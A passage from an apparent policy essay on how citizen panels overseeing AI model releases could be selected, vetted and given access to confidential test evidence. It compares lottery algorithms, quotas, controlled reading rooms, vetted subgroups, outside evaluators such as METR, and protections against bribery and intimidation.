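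A reserve only partly hides who failed vetting. Of 140 candidates, about 30 would fail and about 10 would pass without getting a seat. If the list of candidates became public, an employer who assumed that an unseated candidate had failed would be right 75% of the time. Vetting all 1,000 volunteers would reduce that to 18%, close to the 16% who fail overall, so missing out on a seat would reveal almost nothing. But investigators would then read the finances and foreign contacts of 900 people who never serve, and the agency would pay for seven times as many checks. Organisers who choose a reserve should therefore keep the candidates' names private.

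The public could still verify most of the process. For a Michigan assembly, Flanigan and colleagues helped organisers turn Leximin's lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, repeating the likelier panels so that every line had an equal chance. The organisers then drew a three-digit number from lottery machines during a live broadcast. Volunteers could check their own chance of selection by seeing how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

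Applying this to a maximally random lottery requires a longer list, because the lottery has so many possible panels that the software can only sample from them. By the formula in de Azevedo and Gölz, a list of 10,000 panels for a pool of 1,000 would, with 99% probability, keep everyone's chance of selection within 2.5 percentage points of its intended value.

Organisers could choose a vetted panel through two public draws. They would give each volunteer a code number, draw a reserve by code, have the reserve vetted, and then draw the panel from those who passed. They would need to issue new codes for the second draw, since otherwise anyone who knew a volunteer's code could see whether it was missing. Outsiders could confirm that both draws were fair, but not that the vetting agency had removed people for good reasons. Neither draw would protect against a vetter who wanted to exclude critics.

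### Treating a failed check as a dropout

Organisers name alternates in advance because members often drop out on or just before the first day, when it is too late to recruit anyone. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines 25 American and Canadian assemblies, in which young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people without permanent housing dropped out more often than others. Several of these groups are also more likely to have debts or a criminal record, so a panel could lose more of their members to vetting as well as to dropout.

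The method that Assos and colleagues propose takes five inputs: the quotas, the panel already drawn, the remaining pool, the number of alternates that organisers can afford and each panelist's estimated chance of dropping out. It then chooses the alternates that would best restore the quotas on average:

choose alternates A to minimise: the average, over possible sets of dropouts D, of [the smallest loss that replacements from A can achieve after D has left]

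The loss adds up how far each group falls outside its quota, as a share of that group's maximum. If a group should have between 14 and 16 seats and ends up with 12, the shortfall adds 2/16, or 0.125, to the loss.

A panel of 100 has 2^100 possible sets of dropouts, too many to check. The software therefore simulates a sample of them by tossing a weighted coin for each panelist, and finds the alternates that work best on that sample. Assos and colleagues prove that the sample needed for a near-optimal answer grows only in proportion to the number of alternates times the logarithm of the pool's size. In practice, they used 300 simulated sets.

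They tested the method on three American assemblies. When they assumed that the estimated dropout rates were correct, it needed half as many alternates as panelists to do as well as having the whole pool on standby. The usual practice of drawing a second panel under the same quotas, scaled down if necessary, did consistently worse. The results were less clear for the actual dropouts. In two of the three assemblies, a version that gave everyone the same dropout rate beat the one that used estimates for each person, though in one of those two only a single panelist had dropped out. The estimates for each assembly came from only two others, so they were probably poor. Organisers of the first vetted panels would have no earlier vetted panels from which to estimate dropout rates.

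This method can account for vetting if "dropping out" includes failing, refusing or running out of time. If a panelist has a 10% chance of failing and a 5% chance of leaving for other reasons, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Alternates can fail too, so the method gives them their own dropout rates. Failed checks are in one respect easier to handle than last-minute illness, because organisers learn about them before the panel meets and can vet more people if time allows.

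The software chooses the alternates without any randomness, which is one serious drawback for a vetted panel. Given the same pool and the same estimates, it picks the same people or an equally good set. A vetter who wanted to remove a critic could predict who might fill the seat, and this weakens one of the main protections against biased vetting. Assos and colleagues suggest finding many sets of alternates that are almost equally good and drawing one at random. Organisers could also wait until the agency has vetted everyone in the reserve before deciding who will be a panelist and who an alternate.

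### When the estimates are wrong

A method for choosing alternates can go badly wrong if the estimated dropout rates are off, depending on what it tries to minimise. Assos and colleagues show that if organisers only care whether the final panel meets every quota exactly, a tiny error in the rates can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. In their example, nobody in one group drops out and a few people in the other do, but the estimates are reversed, so the organisers choose alternates for the group that needs none.

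Measuring the size of each shortfall is much safer. If every estimated rate is within γ of the truth, the extra loss is at most 2γ times the number of quota groups, plus a small sampling error. With errors of up to 10 percentage points and 25 groups, that limit is 5, equivalent to losing five groups entirely, so the guarantee is weak on its own. Results in the simulations were much better. The errors had to reach 40 percentage points in one American assembly and more than 60 in another before organisers would have done better to ignore the estimates.

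Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, deal with wrong estimates more directly. They choose a slightly larger panel at the start and expect to lose some of it, instead of naming alternates. Organisers supply the pool, the quotas and the estimated dropout rates, and also choose γ, the largest error they want to guard against, and the lowest and highest chance of selection that any volunteer may have. The method then looks for the panel that does best in the worst case:

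minimise over panels: the maximum, over all dropout patterns consistent with the estimates and γ, of the average size of the worst quota violation

In effect, one part of the software adjusts the panel, another looks for the pattern of dropouts that would damage it most, and the two alternate over many rounds. The result includes fractions of a person, such as 0.4, so a final random step turns each fraction into a yes or a no without changing anyone's chance of selection. Before this rounding, organisers can get as close as they like to the best possible answer by running enough rounds. After it, every volunteer's chance is guaranteed to stay within the limits, but the panel can miss individual quotas by more than before.

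The theory covers people dropping out together, as they might if adjudicators suddenly changed how they treat one country. Gambhir and colleagues' tests on six Australian assemblies covered only independent dropouts, because the step that finds the worst linked pattern was impractical to run. The theory also assumes that organisers have correctly estimated the average number of people who will leave, even if they are wrong about who. For vetting, that number is probably the least certain of all.

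In the tests, the new method came closer to the intended panel size than the earlier one in five of the six assemblies, although in one it left about 63 people for 49 seats. In every assembly, the earlier method gave some volunteers no chance of selection and guaranteed selection to others. Preparing for errors that didn't happen usually did more harm than not preparing for those that did. If the same holds for vetting, organisers should not assume the worst about every group. But a vetted panel is better off with too many cleared members than too few, because organisers can hold a final lottery among them in an afternoon, while finding new ones takes months.

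Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from a small group of researchers, and Flanigan is an author of most of it. They have tested the software on real pools. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 on Panelot, a free website that hosts several of the algorithms. None of those draws shows how well the software would work with a background check.

### What quotas cannot repair

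If nobody in a group can pass vetting, no panel can meet a minimum quota for that group, and the selection software will report that the problem has no solution. Non-citizens, about 8% of American adults, are the clearest case for a panel that needs clearances. Organisers could reserve the seats for recently naturalised citizens, many of whom remember living in the country without a vote. They are a reasonable substitute on some questions, but they have less to fear from the immigration authorities than someone with a temporary visa.

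Drawing panels repeatedly wouldn't help either. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) argues that standing bodies, like the one in German-speaking Belgium that has convened rotating panels since 2019, can represent more groups over time than a single panel can. Americans born in China, for example, could expect about one seat in a random panel of 100 and about ten seats over ten panels. But if hardly any of them could pass vetting, all ten panels would have the same gap.

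Quotas also miss views that organisers do not measure, such as the distrust of officials that may lead people to refuse vetting. Organisers can set quotas for opinions, as the Swiss did with political leaning. If 30% of the public distrusts the government's testers but only 15% of the people who pass vetting do, reserving about 30% of seats for people who distrust the testers would restore their share, provided that organisers asked everyone about this before mentioning the background check.

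A company's supporters could claim to be sceptics to win one of the seats reserved for sceptics. The real sceptics who filled the quota would be those willing to give a federal investigator their bank records. They may be milder than those who refused, and no statistic from the vetted panel would reveal the difference.

The same thing can happen inside any quota group. In the earlier example, restoring group A's 15 seats still left only five members with relatives abroad instead of nine. Finer quotas could help, but each one reduces the number of valid panels, and organisers soon run out of volunteers with the right combinations of characteristics. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that organisers often don't know what share of the population has each combination.

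### Reserving seats for people who are likely to fail

Organisers could set quotas on the traits that vetting screens for. They might require that about 29 of 100 members be immigrants or the children of immigrants, or that people with old convictions hold a certain number of seats. For group A, they would reserve nine seats for members with relatives abroad and six for members without. If 30% of candidates with relatives abroad and 80% of those without passed vetting, organisers would have to vet about 45 and 10 people respectively to be 95% sure of filling each set of seats, for a total of 55 candidates from group A instead of 40.

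A quota applied only after vetting seats people whom adjudicators have approved by the same standard as everyone else. Critics would be right that a quota brings back the risk vetting was meant to remove if it seated people who had failed. Even a quota applied after vetting may add some risk, because vetting misses some betrayers and people with relatives abroad may be over-represented among those it misses.

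If one person in 1,000 would betray the panel, and the earlier assumptions about vetting and relatives abroad hold, a 100-person panel with 15 members who have relatives abroad would have about a 2.9% chance of including at least one betrayer. With 29 such members, the chance would be about 3.3%, a small increase that amounts to one additional betrayer in roughly 260 panels. This estimate assumes that vetting works equally well for people with and without relatives abroad, and nobody knows whether it does.

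Quotas on sensitive traits have other drawbacks. People would have to tell the organisers about a conviction or a debt before they had a seat, and some would rather not volunteer. If the organisers published the quotas, other members might try to guess who held a "conviction" seat. It would be safer to collect the answers confidentially and publish only totals.

The objection about risk becomes much stronger if the quota influences the adjudicators. An adjudicator who knows that the panel still needs two members with family in China, and that it can't meet without them, may approve a file she would otherwise refuse. She might also look harder at everyone in a group she has been told is difficult. Organisers can avoid both problems by sending the agency all the files at once and not telling it which seats are still empty.

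## Can secrets be protected without excluding people?

Quotas and reserves can only change which of the people who pass vetting serve on the panel. Another approach is to limit access to restricted evidence so that most members don't need vetting. An unvetted panel could read the evidence in a controlled room, a vetted subgroup could read it and report to the others, independent experts could answer the panel's questions, or the panel could set limits on risk without seeing any secrets. The estimated odds of a leak under each arrangement depend on the same guesses as before, that one person in 1,000 would betray the panel's secrets and that anyone who knows them has a 1% chance of accidentally revealing something serious.

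### An unvetted panel in a controlled room

American jurors can see classified evidence without a clearance, and a panel could work similarly. In the hospital software example, all 100 members would sign an agreement that made disclosure a crime. They would then read the test report in a guarded room, leaving their phones outside and handing in their notes before going home.

Governments have used such reading rooms for elected politicians. In early 2016, members of Germany's parliament could read a draft trade agreement between the European Union and the United States at the economy ministry, under supervision, without phones and for two hours at a time. That May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the negotiating texts. The source of the leak never became public, so it is unclear whether it came through the reading rooms.

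A controlled room would stop a member from taking home forty pages of attack instructions, but she could still remember which product was vulnerable and roughly how the testers got round the safeguard. With 100 readers, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one wants to leak secrets deliberately and a 63% chance that at least one lets something slip. The room mainly limits how much a leak reveals, and the agency could limit this further by removing details that members don't need, as American judges do when they replace a secret document with a summary. Citizens can decide whether a 40% success rate against hospitals is acceptable without knowing the software's name.

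This arrangement requires the least trust in other people's judgement, because members read the evidence themselves, though someone else still chooses which evidence they see. It also barely changes the panel's makeup, since it excludes only those who refuse to sign. The main obstacle is legal. A company could agree to show its trade secrets to unvetted people, but for classified material Congress would probably have to exempt panelists from clearance, as its own members are exempt.

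### A vetted subgroup that reports back

The panel could instead send 12 of its members, drawn by lot under the quotas, to read the evidence on behalf of the others. If 90% of people pass vetting, officials would need to check about 16 panelists to be almost sure of clearing 12. The other 84 would not be vetted, so a green-card holder could sit on the panel even though she couldn't join the subgroup. The chance that any of the 12 would deliberately betray the secrets would be 0.4%, and the chance that any would reveal something by accident would be 11%.

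The other 88 members would have to trust the 12. The subgroup could tell them that the testers got round the safeguard in eight of 20 attempts, but it couldn't show them the log. Twelve people are also too few to represent the panel's opinions reliably. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members would oppose the release if they had all read the evidence. A random 12 would have a majority against it about two times in three, and a majority in favour about one time in seven. It would therefore be better for the subgroup to report facts and leave the verdict to the full panel.

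Two subgroups of 12 could read the same evidence separately and write separate reports, which would help the rest of the panel spot a mistake or a biased account. But this would double the number of readers, raising the chance of a deliberate leak to 0.8% and of an accidental one to 21%.

Vetting would still skew who is in the subgroup and might leave it less inclined to challenge the testers. The full panel could partly correct for this by writing the questions the subgroup must ask.

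The agency would also want to check the subgroup's report for secrets before the other members read it, and could then delete criticism as well. The panel's rules could limit deletions to a few predefined categories and let the subgroup tell the other members when it thought a deletion was unjustified.

### Independent experts who answer questions

Many of the details that matter are confidential for good reason and hard for a lay person to interpret. The panel could question experts who had already seen the evidence, asking, for example, how many hours it took to get round the safeguard or whether the developer's own tests would have caught the problem. No panel member would need to be vetted or excluded. If six vetted experts had access, the chance that at least one of them would betray the secrets would be about 0.2%, and the panel would not increase the number of people who had seen the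 evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using non-public information, including the inner workings of models, training records and interviews with staff. A few auditors could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary, and directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

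AI companies took steps in this direction in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The leaders of six large technology companies then signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

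Anthropic went further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators with the least access need Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the six are walled off from the rest of METR's staff, and that Anthropic compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks.

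METR has been willing to contradict a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem for a panel. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,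 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A panel that relied on METR would learn what six people had concluded from ambiguous data, with little way to judge whether it would have reached the same conclusions.

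OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones a panel would be asked about before a release.

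Outside investigators also have little time. METR's two investigators and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the three described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

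Experts' independence also depends on who selects and pays them. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although companies give it free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that can grant and withdraw auditors' accreditation. A panel could go further and choose its own experts from the accredited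 list.

Government could supply the experts instead. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But an agency that wanted a model released would be a poor source of independent advice. Lehane says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Government and private assessment will both need more specialists. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. If the same few specialists advise every panel, their mistakes will affect all the panels.

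Some technical methods could reduce the number of people who need to see secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a testing method that hides the evaluator's questions from Google. Experts working for a panel could use it to keep a developer from seeing their tests and training its model to pass them. However, several researchers told NPR that it's often hard to predict from test results how a model will behave elsewhere.

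A panel with legal powers would not have to accept whatever access a company offered its experts. Its rules could require the experts to list everything they had requested but not received. If the missing evidence mattered and no summary was good enough, the release would not go ahead. Excessive secrecy would then block a company's release, much as it can lead an American judge to dismiss a prosecution.

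### A panel that sets limits and sees no secrets

The simplest way to keep secrets from a panel is to give it a task that doesn't require them. Xiyue's August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies should decide in advance what society values and how much risk it will accept, and should later review whether institutions acted accordingly. Xiyue points to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while weighing who should carry the burden. A panel that isn't diagnosing an incident can work slowly, which Xiyue considers an advantage. Keeping technical details from members also avoids creating new ways for those details to leak.

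Under this plan, the 100 citizens might rule that no company may release a model if more than one in 1,000 attempts by an unskilled user to get past its safeguards and attack a hospital would succeed. The citizens would not learn the secret, so spies could not get it from them, and they would not need vetting, except perhaps for conflicts of interest.

The main objection is that a panel can't judge a release on evidence it hasn't seen. Whoever applies the limit to a particular model makes the decision, and hard cases rarely fit a limit exactly. The testers might report one success in 1,500 attempts but add that they had only a week and that a better-funded attacker would probably do better. Someone other than the panel then has to decide whether that result is good enough. People also work out what they find acceptable partly by looking at real cases. A member who was comfortable with a small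 risk in the abstract might change her mind after reading what the attack does to an intensive care unit.

Anthropic's rules show that a written limit can leave room for dispute. The company had set an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. Both had seen the private version of the report, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not.

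Supporters of the plan can answer part of this objection. A panel can decide in advance how to handle doubt, for example by requiring the developer to prove that its model is below the limit, or by counting a rushed test as a failure. It can also name the independent body that applies the limit, and it can set limits after studying detailed cases based on older models, whose flaws are no longer secret.

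The later review is easier to open to unvetted people than the original decision. If the developer has fixed the flaws, an unvetted panel meeting six months after a release could probably read much of what the officials had read. The law could require officials to release the file by then, except for any parts they justified keeping secret. Methods that testers still use would remain restricted. The review couldn't undo a harmful release, but it could change the limit or expose officials who ignored it.

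### Making panelists harder to pressure

Under any arrangement, some members will know something valuable or have a vote worth buying. Organisers can make those members less vulnerable instead of removing them. Most of the evidence on ways of doing this comes from courts, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on a citizen panel.

Adequate pay would help people take part. Federal jurors receive $50 a day. When San Francisco began paying low- and moderate-income jurors $100 a day in 2022, about four in five of them said they could not otherwise have served. It is much less clear that pay prevents corruption. After Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, its officers tried harder to collect bribes from lorry drivers and took more money in total, according to a comparison with neighbouring countries by Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang (2015). Unlike panelists, those officers had long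 been in the habit of taking bribes, but the result is still a reason not to assume that good pay prevents corruption.

Help with debts would more directly benefit people whom vetting would remove. Organisers could pay for credit counselling, negotiate repayment plans or ask lenders to suspend payments. American law already gives soldiers similar help by capping interest at 6% on loans they took out before active duty and letting courts postpone civil cases against them. Congress could extend these rules to panelists. There seems to be no evidence on whether debt relief makes people less likely to sell secrets, and it would do nothing about greedy members who had no money problems.

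Courts often withhold jurors' names when they fear intimidation. This protection failed in the Minneapolis bribery case. The jurors' names were not public, but the defendants had the list, and prosecutors said the plotters used the internet to find the juror's home. A panel has no defendants entitled to a list of its members, so its organisers could guard the names more closely. But anonymity would be harder to keep over a two-year term than over a trial of days or weeks, because a member would have to explain her absences to employers and neighbours.

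Anonymity may also affect judgement. In a 1998 experiment, Donna Hazelwood and John Brigham had student mock juries decide a case. When the evidence was strong, anonymous juries convicted about 70% of the time and identifiable ones about 40%. Anonymous panelists might feel freer to make harsh decisions or to say what they think. Organisers could publish panelists' names once the panel has finished.

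A confidential line for reporting suspicious approaches is cheap and probably more useful than its cost suggests. Suppose a spy approaches members who seem short of money, one after another. Let a be the chance that a member accepts and r the chance that she reports the offer. Otherwise she refuses and says nothing. The spy's chance of succeeding before anyone reports him is

a ÷ (a + r)

Suppose a spy approaches panel members one by one until someone accepts his offer or reports him. If 5% would accept and 20% would report, he succeeds one time in five. If training and an easy-to-use phone line raised the reporting rate to 50%, he would succeed one time in eleven. Members should be able to call the line without losing their seats, even if they have already accepted a few dinners. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst whom a friend recruited for China, would have had many chances to call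 before he handed over any documents.

The line's staff must not work for the agency or company that the panel oversees, because a member might want to report pressure from either. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. That programme concerns governments' use of AI, but a panel should be wary of similar help from a company whose models it judges.

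Threats to relatives are the hardest to counter. The US Marshals Service says it has protected more than 19,000 witnesses and family members since 1971, and that nobody who followed its rules has been killed. But its method, moving people to a new town under a new name, is far too much to ask in return for a few weeks of public service. Ordinary police protection has limits too. In 2009 England's Court of Appeal ordered a trial without a jury for a robbery at Heathrow Airport, partly because protecting jurors from tampering would have been very expensive and might still have failed.

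American agencies cannot guard a panel member's sister in Shanghai. The government could offer the sister a visa, if China let her leave, or protest through diplomats, but there is no good evidence on how often either works. It is more practical to let a threatened member step aside on full pay, without telling the other members why, and have an alternate take over. There is also less reason to threaten a member who has seen no secrets, which is an advantage of every arrangement except the controlled room.

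### Fairer vetting for those who need it

A subgroup or a team of experts would still need checks, and some governments will insist on checking the whole panel. The standard American guidelines for security clearances are broad because a clearance may last for decades and cover many kinds of secret. Checks for a panel could be much narrower, based on what its members will see.

If panel members will see a company's trade secrets, the obvious concerns are that they work for a rival, own shares, are suing the company or owe money to someone with a stake in the outcome. A criminal conviction from the 1990s has no bearing on any of these. If they will see details of an unpatched security flaw, vetters would have reason to look for links to foreign intelligence services and convictions for hacking or extortion. The law would need to allow this narrower test for classified material, because the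 13 guidelines currently apply to everyone who needs a clearance.

The body that clears panel members should not answer to the company or the agency under scrutiny. Investigators could collect the facts from government files and pass them to a small board, as Norway does for its intelligence oversight committee. Congress or the courts could appoint the board for fixed terms and exclude anyone who had recently worked for an AI company or a testing agency. The board should never learn a panel member's views on the question before the panel. A board appointed by politicians can still be biased, so an outside inspector should be able to read every refusal, including the secret reasons.

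Anyone the board refuses should get written reasons. If the full reasons are secret, the board can give the gist. In some national security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the person affected but generally can't discuss it with them. A panelist could have one too, which would be better than the silence that surrounded the accountant in the "Persons Unknown" case.

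Appeals need to be fast. One American contractor's case took just over a year from the statement of reasons to the final ruling. A panel's rules could give a member two weeks to reply and the appeal body two weeks to decide, while an alternate attended in her place. People drawn by lot may need a special appeal body. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel hears cases from existing staff and contractors but not from new recruits, whose position is closer to a citizen panelist's.

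Conditional approval would let a panel keep some people whom a yes-or-no decision would exclude. A member with a brother in Karachi, for instance, could read everything except material about Pakistan. DCSA doesn't offer conditional approval for concerns about foreign influence, so a panel would need its own rule.

Publishing how many people are rejected from each group would let outsiders look for bias, but one panel's figures would show very little. Suppose officials check 111 people, 17 of them from a minority, and reject 20% of the minority but 10% of everyone else. They would reject three or four members of the minority instead of one or two, which could easily be chance. Over ten such panels, they would reject about 34 instead of 17, which would be very hard to explain by chance. Pooling the figures would also make it harder to identify anyone. The totals should count separately the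 people who failed the check, those who refused it and those who ran out of time.

### Comparing the arrangements

The percentages in the table are the chances that at least one person who sees the secrets would be willing to betray them, using the hypothetical rates above. The other ratings are rough judgements. The table includes a fully vetted panel for comparison.

| Arrangement | Representation | Secrecy | Independence | Cost |
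|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully vetted panel of 100 | Weakest: loses non-citizens and people who fail or refuse vetting | Moderate (3.3%) | Moderate: members read the evidence, but vetters influence who they are | High: about 140 checks with a reserve |
| Unvetted panel in a controlled room | Strong | Weakest (9.5%), though members can't take copies | Strong: members judge for themselves, from documents that others select | Low to moderate: secure rooms and staff |
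| Vetted subgroup of 12 | Strong for the panel, weaker for the subgroup | Strong (0.4%) | Moderate: 88 members rely on 12 and on the vetters | Moderate: about 16 checks |
| Six cleared experts answering questions | Strong for the panel; the experts represent nobody | Strong (0.2%) | Varies: weak if the company picks and pays them, fairly strong if the panel does | Moderate to high: months of scarce specialists' time |
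| Panel that only sets values and limits | Strong | Strongest: no panelist sees a secret | Strong on the limits, weak on any single release | Low |
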